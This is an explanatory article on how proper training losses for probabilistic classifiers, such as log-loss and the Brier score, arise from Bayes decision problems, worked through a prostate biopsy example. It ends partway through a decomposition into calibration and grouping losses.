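# Deriving Training Losses for Probabilistic Classifiers from the Bayes Decision Rule

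## Class probabilities and the Bayes decision rule

A probabilistic classifier outputs a probability for each class a case might belong to. A bank can use one to estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, and a doctor can use one to estimate the chance that a patient has a disease. The bank must then decide whether to refuse the payment or let it through, and the doctor whether to treat the patient or wait. The Bayes decision rule, a standard method from decision theory, picks the action with the lowest expected loss. People normally apply the rule only after training, but they can also work backwards from the decisions to find a training loss function (the score that training minimises) that suits them.

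Deciding whether to biopsy a man for prostate cancer has all the parts of a Bayes decision problem. In *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a model for this decision to the records of 260 men at a hospital in Shenzhen. The inputs are the man's age, a radiologist's score for how suspicious the prostate looks on an MRI, and two quantities derived from prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood. The model outputs the probability that the man has clinically significant cancer, which biopsies found in 112 of the 260 men.

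The inputs are x, and the outcome y is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. The true probability of cancer for a man with inputs x is η(x), and the model's predicted probability is q(x). A biopsy reveals y but never η(x), so nobody can check a single prediction against the true probability. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call the "true distribution" ill-defined outside simulations and prefer to judge predictions against an explicit reference distribution. The algebra is the same whether η(x) comes from a true distribution or a reference distribution.

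### From probabilities to actions

A probability alone does not determine what to do. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a predicted cancer risk of 40%. If no one knows whether 40% is high or low for this purpose, the model does not help in deciding on a biopsy. The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be, which a cost matrix specifies with one entry for every combination of action and true class. Suppose an unnecessary biopsy has a cost of 1, a missed cancer has a cost of 4, and correct decisions have a cost of 0.

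| Action | Cancer (y = 1) | No cancer (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0 | 1 |
| Send home | 4 | 0 |

The entries of the cost matrix can be in units other than money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, allows them to measure wasted time or the severity of an illness. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, advises developers to choose the entries with help from experts in the task.

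The expected cost of an action is the average of its entries in the matrix, each weighted by the probability of the class it belongs to. The Bayes decision rule is to choose, for each case, the action whose expected cost is lowest:

decision(x) = the action a that minimises Σ C(a, y) · P(y | x), summed over the classes y.

Making this choice for each case also minimises the average cost over the whole population, because that average is the mean of the individual expected costs.

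With two classes and two actions the rule reduces to a single cut-off. Call the cost of a false positive (here an unnecessary biopsy) c_FP and the cost of a false negative (a missed cancer) c_FN. A biopsy goes wrong only if the man has no cancer, so its expected cost is (1 − η(x)) · c_FP. Sending him home goes wrong only if he has cancer, at an expected cost of η(x) · c_FN. The biopsy is at least as cheap when

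(1 − η(x)) · c_FP ≤ η(x) · c_FN,

and collecting the terms in η(x) gives

η(x) ≥ t, where t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Here t is the decision threshold. If an unnecessary biopsy costs 1 and a missed cancer costs 4, then t = 1/5 = 0.2. For a man with a 30% chance of cancer, the expected cost is 0.7 for a biopsy and 1.2 for sending him home, so he should have the biopsy even though he is probably healthy. At a 10% chance, the expected costs are 0.9 and 0.4, so he should go home. Elkan gives another example of this effect, in which a bank rationally declines a large card payment even though it believes the payment is probably legitimate. Picking the most probable class, the default in much of machine learning, amounts to setting t = 0.5, which is the right threshold when both mistakes cost the same.

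The formula can also be used to work out the relative costs implied by a threshold. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, as Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. They guess that patients' thresholds range from about 10% to 40%. A 10% threshold means that a missed cancer counts nine times as much as an unnecessary biopsy, and a 40% threshold means that it counts one and a half times as much. Thresholds depend on the available treatment as well as on the patient's temperament. Better treatment lowers the threshold because the patient has more to lose if a cancer is missed.

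Multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same positive number does not change any decision. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can rescale them to add up to one. A false positive then costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t. In the biopsy case, these costs are 0.2 and 0.8.

Correct decisions sometimes have losses or gains too, and then the threshold depends on the difference in loss between acting and not acting. Let A be how much worse it is to act than not to act when y = 0, and B how much worse it is not to act than to act when y = 1. If both are positive, the threshold is t = A / (A + B). In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate payment and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. It should therefore refuse a $100 payment once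 the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches just under 4%. The same model can serve both payments because it outputs a probability. If it output only the label "fraud" or "legitimate", its built-in threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

The rule does not require one action per class. Suppose doctors can also refer the patient to a specialist, which costs 0.5 units (an appointment and some delay) whether or not he has cancer. This adds a third row to the cost matrix, and the rule now compares three expected costs.

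| η(x) | Send home | Biopsy | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Send home |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 0.70 | 2.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Biopsy |

Referral has the lowest expected loss for probabilities between 0.125 and 0.5. The decision rule now has three actions and two thresholds, although there are still only two classes. Referral would never be worth choosing if its loss were above 0.8, because the better of the other two actions always has an expected loss of at most 0.8.

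All of this assumes that η(x) is known, but in practice the doctor has only the model's estimate, q(x). The usual procedure is to apply the rule with q(x) in place of η(x). The quality of the decisions then depends on how the model estimates its probabilities.

### How classifiers are trained

Training starts from a set of N past cases with known outcomes and a family of candidate models. In logistic regression, which Zhang and colleagues used, each candidate multiplies the inputs by a set of weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function that turns it into a number between 0 and 1. A neural network does something far more elaborate to the inputs but often ends with the same S-shaped step. A loss function L(y, q) scores one prediction against one outcome, and training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss,

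(1/N) · Σ L(yₙ, q(xₙ)).

The usual choice of L comes from the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to prefer the model under which the observed outcomes were most probable. A model that predicts q gives probability q to cancer and 1 − q to no cancer. One can write both cases at once as q^y · (1 − q)^(1−y), since one of the two exponents is always zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of the whole data set, the likelihood, is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which model comes out on top. Reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise, and dividing by N gives

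−(1/N) · Σ [ yₙ · log q(xₙ) + (1 − yₙ) · log(1 − q(xₙ)) ].

This is the average log-loss, or cross-entropy, where the log-loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, follows the same steps and concludes that minimising log-loss is the same as maximising likelihood.

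A small example shows that maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing average log-loss. Suppose a model predicts cancer risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for three men, and only the third turns out to have cancer. The likelihood is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and the average log-loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.228. A second model that predicts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.384 and an average log-loss of 0.319. The first model has the higher likelihood and therefore the lower log-loss, because for a given set of cases the average log-loss is a decreasing function of the likelihood.

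Another advantage of log-loss is that its expected value is lowest when q(x) = η(x). A large family of losses, the proper losses, share this property, so maximum likelihood is a default rather than a necessity. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, observe that most statisticians would use maximum likelihood to fit class probabilities, and then devote their paper to the many alternatives.

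This derivation does not use the costs of 1 and 4, so two hospitals with the same records would train the same model even if they had opposite views on how bad unnecessary biopsies are.

### Three ways for probabilities to fall short

A model is calibrated if, for every probability q, the event happens in a fraction q of the cases to which the model gives probability q. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard illustration, in which a forecaster is well calibrated if 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur in the long run.

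Discrimination is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, regardless of the predictions' exact values. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen man without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The Shenzhen model had an AUC of 0.864, corrected for testing the model on the same men it was fitted to.

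Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. Vickers and colleagues studied 740 men with raised PSA levels, of whom 192 (26%) had cancer. A forecaster who gave every man a 26% risk would be perfectly calibrated for that group but would not distinguish the men with cancer from those without. At a threshold of 0.2, a doctor using this forecast would send all 740 for biopsy, with an average decision loss of 0.74 units per man. This is better than the loss of 1.04 from sending everyone home, but the doctor could have made the same decision from the base rate alone. Ferrer and Ramos use the same kind of forecaster to argue that calibration alone does not measure a classifier's worth. Conversely, a model that gave 15% to every man with cancer and 5% to every man without would discriminate perfectly, but a doctor using it at the same threshold would send every man with cancer home.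 Relabelling 15% as 100% and 5% as 0% would fix this model, but no relabelling can help the base-rate forecaster, because it gives every man the same risk. A later section examines how much each kind of fault adds to the decision loss.

The third shortcoming, misspecification, is a property of the family of models rather than of any one set of predictions. A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces the true probabilities. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, compares models with and without this problem using simulated data, where η(x) is known. In one version, a weighted sum of two inputs, passed through the S-shaped function, generates the true probabilities, so logistic regression can match them exactly. The other version adds a sine wave in the first input and a product of the two inputs, so logistic regression on the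 original inputs cannot match the true probabilities however much data it has.

Berzal warns that maximum likelihood gives inaccurate estimates when the assumed distribution fits the data badly. For a yes-or-no outcome, this warning applies mainly to the assumed relation between the inputs and the probability of a yes, because the outcome has a Bernoulli distribution whatever that probability is. For real patients, the assumed relation is probably always wrong to some degree.

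### Whether the costs belong in training

There is a good case for leaving the costs out of training. Elkan recommends learning the classifier from the training data as they stand and applying the costs afterwards, through the decision rule. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) note that methods that act only after training have a practical advantage, since the model doesn't have to be retrained when the costs change. If q(x) were equal to η(x) for every patient, the same probabilities would give the best possible decisions under every cost matrix.

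When a model cannot predict every probability correctly, training on log-loss can favor the wrong errors. Suppose again that the biopsy threshold is 0.2. One patient has a true risk of 60% and the model predicts 80%. He gets a biopsy either way, so the error does not affect the decision. Another has a true risk of 25% and the model predicts 18%. He goes home when he should have had a biopsy, at an expected loss of 0.25 units. Yet the harmless error adds about 0.105 to the expected log-loss, and the harmful one only about 0.015. If a family of models can avoid only one of these errors, training on log-loss will tend to avoid the harmless one. This raises the question of whether the training loss should depend on the decisions the probabilities will be used to make.

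## How a decision problem defines a training loss

A decision problem contains everything needed to score a prediction. Suppose a doctor treats the model's probability as true and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Once the patient's true condition is known, the actual loss from that action can serve as the training loss for the prediction. Training can then minimise the average of these losses over past cases, just as it would minimise the average log-loss.

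Ferrer and Ramos build the loss in three steps:

1. Choose a cost function C(h, d), the cost of decision d when the true class is h. This is the cost matrix again, with the true class written first.
2. Let the Bayes rule choose a decision, d_B(q), as if the prediction q were the true probability.
3. Charge the prediction with the cost of that decision: C*(h, q) = C(h, d_B(q)).

The original cost C applies to actions, while C* applies to probabilities. For the biopsy problem with a referral option, the construction gives the following loss.

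| Prediction q | Decision d_B(q) | Loss if cancer, C*(1, q) | Loss if no cancer, C*(0, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Send home | 4 | 0 |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | Refer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 or above | Biopsy | 0 | 1 |

For a man who has cancer, a prediction of 0.1 has a loss of 4 and a prediction of 0.3 has a loss of 0.5. At exactly 0.125 and 0.5, two decisions have the same expected loss, so a convention is needed to choose between them. Brümmer (2010) adds a tie-breaking function to the definition for this reason in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech*. The convention can change the loss for a prediction exactly on a threshold, but not the lowest expected loss.

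The same three steps work when there are infinitely many possible decisions and outcomes. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie et al., 2026) applies them to an adversary who tries to guess a secret number from published statistics. The adversary names an interval of fixed width and succeeds if it contains the number. The Bayes decision is the interval that the adversary considers most likely to contain the number, and the resulting score is 0 if that interval does contain it and 1 if it does not.

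### Why the loss is proper

A loss is proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability, whatever the true probability is. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. The loss C* is always proper, and the proof takes one line. If the true probabilities are p, with p_h for class h, and the model predicts q, then, summing over the classes,

Σ p_h · C(h, d_B(q)) ≥ min over d of Σ p_h · C(h, d) = Σ p_h · C(h, d_B(p)).

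The left side is the expected loss from predicting q, and the right side is the expected loss from predicting p. The inequality holds because d_B(q) is one of the available decisions, so it cannot do better than the best of them. This argument holds for any number of classes and any cost matrix.

The word "proper" comes from the study of forecasters. Brümmer gives the example of a weather forecaster who has worked out a probability of rain but is free to announce a different one. If a proper loss determines the score, the forecaster cannot improve their expected score by announcing a different probability. In training, the same property means that a flexible enough model with enough data can reach the lowest expected loss by predicting the true probabilities.

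Some natural-looking losses, such as the absolute error |y − q|, do not have this property. If the true probability is 0.3, predicting 0.3 gives an expected error of 0.42, but predicting 0 gives only 0.3. Minimising this loss pushes predictions to 0 or 1. Buja and colleagues find that among the power losses |y − q|^r, only the squared error, r = 2, is proper.

With finitely many actions, C* is proper but not strictly proper. For a man whose true risk is 0.3 in the referral problem, every prediction from 0.125 up to 0.5 leads to a referral and an expected loss of 0.5, so 0.3 ties with 0.15 and 0.45. Such ties are unavoidable because there are infinitely many possible predictions but only finitely many actions, and predictions that lead to the same action have the same loss. Ferrer and Ramos point out that two classifiers can get the same score under one cost matrix although their probabilities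 differ and would lead to different decisions under another. A second hospital with a different threshold could not rely on the model to distinguish 0.15 from 0.45, because both predictions had the same loss in training.

A strictly proper loss therefore needs infinitely many possible decisions. For example, the decision can be a probability d that the doctor writes in the patient's record, with a cost of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurs. If the doctor believes the probability is q, writing d = q minimises the expected cost, so C* is the log-loss. If the cost is instead the squared difference between d and the outcome, the best entry is again q, and C* is the Brier score.

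The same construction proves the converse, that every proper loss arises from some decision problem. Given a proper loss L, let the decisions be all the probabilities one could announce, and let L(h, d) be the cost of announcing d when the class is h. Because L is proper, announcing q is a best decision for someone who believes q. If we break ties in favour of q, C* equals L.

This converse is less informative than it sounds, because announcing a probability does not itself help a patient. To connect a loss such as log-loss to real decisions, we need to know more about the structure of the loss.

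### The lower envelope

With two classes, a decision problem can be drawn as a graph with the true probability η on the horizontal axis and expected cost on the vertical axis. Each action d is a straight line, because its expected cost, (1 − η) · C(0, d) + η · C(1, d), is linear in η. The line runs from the action's cost for a healthy man at η = 0 to its cost for a man with cancer at η = 1. The line for sending a man home rises from 0 to 4, the line for biopsy falls from 1 to 0, and the line for referral is level at 0.5.

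The Bayes rule picks the lowest line at each probability. The minimum expected cost, M(η), therefore follows the lower edge of the whole bundle:

M(η) = min(4η, 0.5, 1 − η).

This lower envelope rises steeply to 0.5 at η = 0.125, stays level until η = 0.5, and then falls to 0 at η = 1. It has a corner at each threshold. If an action is never worth choosing, its line lies above the envelope everywhere, as the referral line would if referral cost 0.9. A lower envelope of straight lines is always concave, so it can bend downwards but never upwards.

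Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that the whole loss follows from this curve. A prediction q picks out the line that touches the envelope at q. If the true probability is η, the expected loss is the height of that line at η. Writing R(η, q) for the expected loss and M′ for the slope of M, this is

R(η, q) = M(q) + (η − q) · M′(q).

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state the theorem in both directions: a loss is proper exactly when its minimum expected loss is concave and its expected loss has this form. At the two ends of the graph the outcome is certain, so the heights of the line there are the losses for the two outcomes. Writing L0(q) for the loss when y = 0 and L1(q) for the loss when y = 1,

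L0(q) = M(q) − q · M′(q) and L1(q) = M(q) + (1 − q) · M′(q).

Any concave curve M(η) therefore gives a proper loss. For example, M(η) = η(1 − η) has slope 1 − 2η, so the formulas give L0(q) = q² and L1(q) = (1 − q)², which is the Brier score. Shannon's entropy, M(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), gives log-loss. Brümmer calls M the generalised entropy for any cost function, because it is high where even the best decision has a high expected cost.

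On the graph, the regret of a prediction q is the vertical gap at η between the line for q and the envelope. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the gap is never negative, which is another proof that the loss is proper. The gap is a Bregman divergence, and for the Brier score it equals (q − η)². A finite list of actions gives an envelope made of straight pieces, and the gap is zero whenever q and η lie under the same piece, so the loss cannot be strictly proper.

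The graph can also be used to turn some losses back into real decision problems. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues prove in *U-Calibration* (2023) that if M consists of finitely many straight pieces, a finite list of actions produces exactly the corresponding loss. Each piece corresponds to one action, and extending the piece to both edges of the graph gives that action's two costs. A smooth arch has a different tangent line at every point, so it would require infinitely many actions.

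### Proper losses as sums of threshold costs

The referral problem has three actions and two thresholds, but it is the sum of two simpler problems with one threshold each. Let L_t(y, q) be the cost of a yes-or-no decision with threshold t. It is t for a false positive (q ≥ t and y = 0), 1 − t for a false negative (q < t and y = 1), and 0 otherwise. The loss for the referral problem is then

C*(y, q) = 4 · L_0.125(y, q) + 1 · L_0.5(y, q).

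A few cases confirm this. For a healthy man with a prediction of 0.7, both thresholds produce a false positive, and the total is 4 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 1, the cost of an unnecessary biopsy. For a man with cancer and a prediction of 0.05, both thresholds produce a false negative, and the total is 4 × 0.875 + 0.5 = 4. For a prediction of 0.3, the total is 0.5, the cost of a referral, whether or not the man has cancer.

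The multipliers 4 and 1 are the amounts by which the envelope's slope drops at each threshold, from 4 to 0 at 0.125 and from 0 to −1 at 0.5. Without referral, the envelope has a single corner at 0.2, where its slope drops from 4 to −1, so the loss is 5 · L_0.2, which gives the familiar error penalties of 1 and 4.

Any decision problem with two classes and finitely many actions breaks up in this way, with one threshold cost for each corner of its envelope. If we add more and more actions, the corners merge into a smooth curve and the sum becomes an integral. This is the idea behind the mixture theorem. Buja and colleagues credit it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Savage in 1971, with the most general version due to Schervish in 1989. According to the theorem, essentially every proper loss for two classes is a weighted sum of threshold costs:

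L(y, q) = ∫ L_t(y, q) · w(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where the weight function w(t) is never negative. When y = 0, every threshold up to q produces a false positive at a cost of t. When y = 1, every threshold above q produces a false negative at a cost of 1 − t. The losses for the two outcomes are therefore

L0(q) = ∫ t · w(t) dt, for t from 0 to q,

L1(q) = ∫ (1 − t) · w(t) dt, for t from q to 1.

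For example, if many doctors see the same prediction but have different thresholds, the weight w(t) is the number of doctors with threshold t, and the training loss is the sum of the losses from their decisions.

For smooth losses, the theorem follows from a short calculation. The expected loss is R(η, q) = (1 − η) · L0(q) + η · L1(q). If the loss is proper, R is lowest at q = η, so its slope in q must be zero there:

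(1 − η) · L0′(η) + η · L1′(η) = 0.

Rearranging gives L0′(η)/η = −L1′(η)/(1 − η). Call this common value w(η). Then L0′(q) = q · w(q) and L1′(q) = −(1 − q) · w(q), and integrating these gives the two formulas above. Substituting them into the slope of R gives

∂R/∂q = (q − η) · w(q).

If w is positive, the expected loss falls until q reaches η and rises afterwards, so η is the only minimum. A negative weight would make η a maximum instead. Every non-negative weight function therefore gives a proper loss, and the loss is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight. A problem with finitely many actions has weight at only a few thresholds and none between them, so its loss is proper but not strictly proper.

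Reid and Williamson also relate the weight function to the lower envelope M by w(t) = −M″(t), so the weight at a threshold is the rate at which the envelope's slope decreases there. A designer can therefore specify a proper loss by choosing its weight function, its envelope, or just one of L0 and L1, and then derive the rest.

The formulas for L0 and L1 set the loss of a perfect prediction to zero, but in practice even the best decision often has a nonzero cost. Brümmer shows that adding a fixed amount to every cost for a given true class leaves all decisions unchanged and raises every model's average loss on a data set by the same amount. The costs for each class can therefore be shifted so that the best decision costs zero. In Elkan's example of a $100 card payment, approving a fraudulent payment costs $120 more than refusing it, and refusing a legitimate one costs $22 more than approving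 it. The loss is therefore 142 · L_t with t = 22/142, the same 15% threshold as before.

### The weight functions of standard losses

Log-loss has the weight function w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). The factor t cancels in the formula for L0 and the factor 1 − t cancels in the formula for L1:

L0(q) = ∫ 1/(1 − t) dt from 0 to q = −log(1 − q),

L1(q) = ∫ 1/t dt from q to 1 = −log q.

The Brier score has a constant weight. With w(t) = 2, the integrals are L0(q) = q² and L1(q) = (1 − q)². Many authors, including Buja and colleagues, set the weight to 1, which halves both losses but gives the same fitted model.

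Boosting adds many simple classifiers together into a score F, usually by minimising an exponential loss, which is e^(−F) when y = 1 and e^F when y = 0. Buja and colleagues convert the score into a probability with q = 1/(1 + e^(−2F)), which makes the exponential loss a proper loss for q. Misclassification loss is 1 when q is on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. All its weight is at that single threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

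| Loss | L0(q) | L1(q) | Weight w(t) | w(0.01) | w(0.2) | w(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | q² | (1 − q)² | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-loss | −log(1 − q) | −log q | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 101 | 6.25 | 4 |
| Boosting loss | √(q/(1 − q)) | √((1 − q)/q) | ½ · (t(1 − t))^(−3/2) | 508 | 7.8 | 4 |
| Misclassification loss | 1 if q ≥ 0.5 | 1 if q < 0.5 | All at t = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Point mass of 2 |

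The table shows the assumptions behind maximum likelihood. Log-loss has a weight of about 101 at a threshold of 0.01 and 4 at a threshold of 0.5. In the crowd of doctors, this means that for every doctor who considers a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy equally bad, about 25 consider the missed cancer 99 times as bad. Boosting loss puts even more weight on extreme thresholds. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting works well in spite of its loss, because its models are very flexible.

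All four weight functions are also symmetric, with w(t) = w(1 − t). Log-loss, for example, has a weight of 6.25 at thresholds of both 0.2 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 means that an unnecessary biopsy is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and few urologists would agree with that. None of the standard losses reflects that one mistake is usually more serious than the other.

The relative weights at different thresholds depend on how we scale the costs. Here the two costs always add up to 1. Brümmer instead sets the cost of a false negative to 1/t and the cost of a false positive to 1/(1 − t). With those costs, log-loss is the integral over all thresholds with equal weight on each. Ferrer and Ramos also obtain log-loss from a uniform weight, for the same reason. Whether log-loss treats all thresholds equally or favours extreme ones therefore depends on the scaling.

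The share of a penalty that comes from each range of thresholds does not depend on the scaling. Suppose a man with cancer received a prediction of 0.001. His log-loss is −log 0.001, or about 6.91. The thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 contribute log 10, or about 2.30, as do those from 0.01 to 0.1 and those from 0.1 to 1. A third of the penalty therefore comes from doctors who would order a biopsy at a risk of less than 1%. The range that Vickers and colleagues guess for real patients, 10% to 40%, accounts for only 20%. With the Brier score, that range accounts for 45% of the penalty, and thresholds below 1% account for less than 2%.

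The large weights near 0 and 1 also make log-loss unbounded. If a man with cancer received a prediction of exactly 0, his log-loss would be infinite, whereas his Brier score would be 1. A single confident mistake can therefore dominate the average log-loss of a data set.

Log-loss can also be justified without reference to decisions. The slope of a proper loss with respect to the prediction is −(y − q) · w(q), so w(q) determines how much weight the error y − q gets in training. An outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), and the weight function of log-loss is one divided by this variance. Outcomes are less noisy when q is near 0 or 1, so an error of a given size is stronger evidence there. Weighting errors this way makes efficient use of the data when the model is correct. Buja and colleagues argue that efficiency is often the wrong concern with binary outcomes, since the main problem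 is usually a misspecified model.

### The cost of a small error

The mixture theorem also shows where the regret of an inaccurate prediction comes from. Integrating the slope (q − η) · w(q) from the true probability to the predicted one gives

R(η, q) − R(η, η) = ∫ (t − η) · w(t) dt, for t from η to q.

Only thresholds between the true risk and the prediction contribute to the excess loss, because a doctor with any other threshold would make the same decision with either number. In the earlier example of two patients and a biopsy threshold of 0.2, the harmless error (a prediction of 80% for a true risk of 60%) gets all its excess log-loss from thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, which are irrelevant to the doctor's decision. If we put all the weight at 0.2 by using the loss 5 · L_0.2, this error has no excess loss, and the harmful one (a prediction of 18% for a true risk of 25%) has an excess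 loss of 0.25, which is the true regret of the decision.

When w changes little between η and q, we can treat it as constant and take it out of the integral. What remains is the local approximation

excess loss ≈ ½ · w(η) · (q − η)².

This is exact for the Brier score because its weight is constant. For log-loss, it is accurate for small errors and rough for larger ones.

| True probability η | Prediction q | Excess log-loss | Approximation |
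|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.0152 | 0.0131 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0031 | 0.0051 |

An error of one percentage point increases the expected loss about 16 times as much at a true risk of 1% as at 50%. The approximation gives a ratio of 25, which is too high because w falls by almost half between 0.01 and 0.02.

When predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, every smooth proper loss behaves like a squared error multiplied by a weight. If the family of models can match all the true probabilities, every error can shrink to zero and the weights hardly matter. Otherwise, the weights affect which errors remain, so it is worth choosing w for a particular use.

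### More than two classes

Much of this theory carries over to problems with many classes, such as deciding which of several diseases a patient has. C* is constructed and proved proper in the same way. The possible predictions form a triangle with three classes and a tetrahedron with four. The expected cost of an action is now a flat sheet above this shape instead of a line, and M is still the lower envelope, meaning the lowest sheet at each point. Kleinberg and colleagues show that every concave function M still defines a proper loss through its tangents. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) treats this as the standard description of multiclass losses and cites recent studies that trained language models on proper losses other than log-loss.

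A training loss is easier to minimise if it is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's scores. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* (2016) proves that every concave M comes from at least one set of convex losses.

For any number of classes, adding up the losses from several decision problems with positive weights gives a proper loss, although not every proper loss can necessarily be built this way. Log-loss still can. Ferrer and Ramos describe a family of cost matrices in which each class has a positive number, the numbers add up to 1, and the cost of misclassifying a case is inversely proportional to the number for its true class. Adding up the resulting losses, with equal weight on every such set of numbers, gives the multiclass log-loss.

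With two classes, every proper loss is a weighted sum of the threshold costs L_t, a family with one parameter. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no comparable family exists for four or more classes. If a family of bounded proper losses is described by a fixed, finite number of parameters and varies reasonably smoothly with them, some bounded proper loss is not a weighted sum of its members. The theorem does not settle the case of three classes.

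The reason is the way the sheets meet. With two classes, the envelope bends at isolated points. We could sharpen the corner at 0.125 without changing the corner at 0.5, so we can split the loss into one part for each threshold. With more classes, the sheets meet along creases, and the creases meet each other. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to construct surfaces that cannot be split at all. If such a surface were a sum of concave parts, every part would have to be flat wherever the whole is flat, because concave parts cannot cancel each other's bends. Each part could therefore bend only along the existing creases, and only in the same direction as the whole. In their surfaces, the connections between creases force a single scale factor on all of them, so each part is a scaled copy of the original surface, apart from a possible tilt. These surfaces can have any number of flat pieces, so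 no fixed number of parameters can describe them all.

One workaround is to treat a problem with many classes as several two-class problems. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) includes proper losses that sum a two-class loss over pairs of classes. Another option is to score each class's probability as a separate yes-or-no prediction and add up the scores. Both methods give usable training losses, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that scoring each class separately can hide serious errors even with three classes.

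Their example is a sequence of forecasts in which each class's probability is perfectly calibrated on its own. For instance, class 1 occurs in two-thirds of the rounds where its forecast probability is 2/3. A user of these forecasts chooses between two actions. The first pays 3, 6 or 5 when class 1, 2 or 3 occurs, and the second pays 5, 3 or 0. In one-ninth of the rounds, the forecast is 2/3 for class 1, 1/3 for class 2 and 0 for class 3. Under this forecast, the second action has a slightly higher expected payoff, 4.33 against 4, so the user chooses it. But class 2 occurs in all of those rounds, and the user receives 3 instead of 6.

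In every other round the user chooses the first action, which is also the best choice for someone who knows only that the three classes are equally common. Over the whole sequence, following the forecasts therefore lowers the user's average payoff by 1/3 per round compared with ignoring them. Yet under every bounded proper loss that scores the classes separately, these forecasts do at least as well as a constant forecast of 1/3 for each class. The error shows up only when the loss scores the three class probabilities jointly, as C* does when we build it from the user's payoffs.

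## How calibration and discrimination each affect decisions

A high expected loss can have several causes, and the loss alone does not identify which one is present. The model's probabilities may be too high or too low, it may give the same probability to cases with different risks, or the outcome may be hard to predict from the available inputs. Each problem has a different remedy, and a problem that leads to worse decisions at one threshold can be harmless at another.

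A hypothetical example shows all of these effects. A model predicts a cancer risk of 20% for 500 men and 80% for another 500. The model does not use family history, which strongly affects risk among the men given a 20% prediction.

| Men | Prediction q | True risk η | Cancer rate at this prediction, c(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 without a family history | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 250 with a family history | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
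| 500 others | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The calibration curve c(q) is the fraction of cases with prediction q in which the event happens, which is also the average of η over those cases. A calibrated model has c(q) = q, but this model's predictions are too extreme by ten percentage points in both halves.

### Splitting the expected loss

The previous section wrote R(η, q) for the expected loss of predicting q when the true probability is η, and M(η) for the lowest possible expected loss. Because R is linear in η, its average over all the cases with prediction q is R(c, q), where c is short for c(q). Adding and subtracting M(c) and M(η) splits the expected loss into three parts:

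E[L(y, q)] = E[R(c, q) − M(c)] + E[M(c) − M(η)] + E[M(η)].

Here E is an average over all cases. The terms on the right are, in order, the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Calibration loss cannot be negative, because a proper loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency c. Grouping loss cannot be negative either, because M is concave, so the average of M over several values of η is never higher than M at their average. Irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if the model predicted η for every case.

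For the Brier score, the calibration loss is the average of (c − q)², the grouping loss is the average variance of η among cases with the same prediction, and the irreducible loss is the average of η(1 − η). For log-loss, the calibration loss is the average of

c · log(c/q) + (1 − c) · log((1 − c)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between c and q. The grouping loss is the entropy of c minus the average entropy of η, and the irreducible loss is the average entropy of η.

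In the example, both predictions differ from the observed rate by 0.1, so the Brier calibration loss is 0.01. Among the men with a prediction of 20%, each true risk is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, so the variance is 0.04. The other half has no variance, so the grouping loss is 0.02 overall.

| Loss | Total | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
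| Log-loss | 0.639 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.560 |

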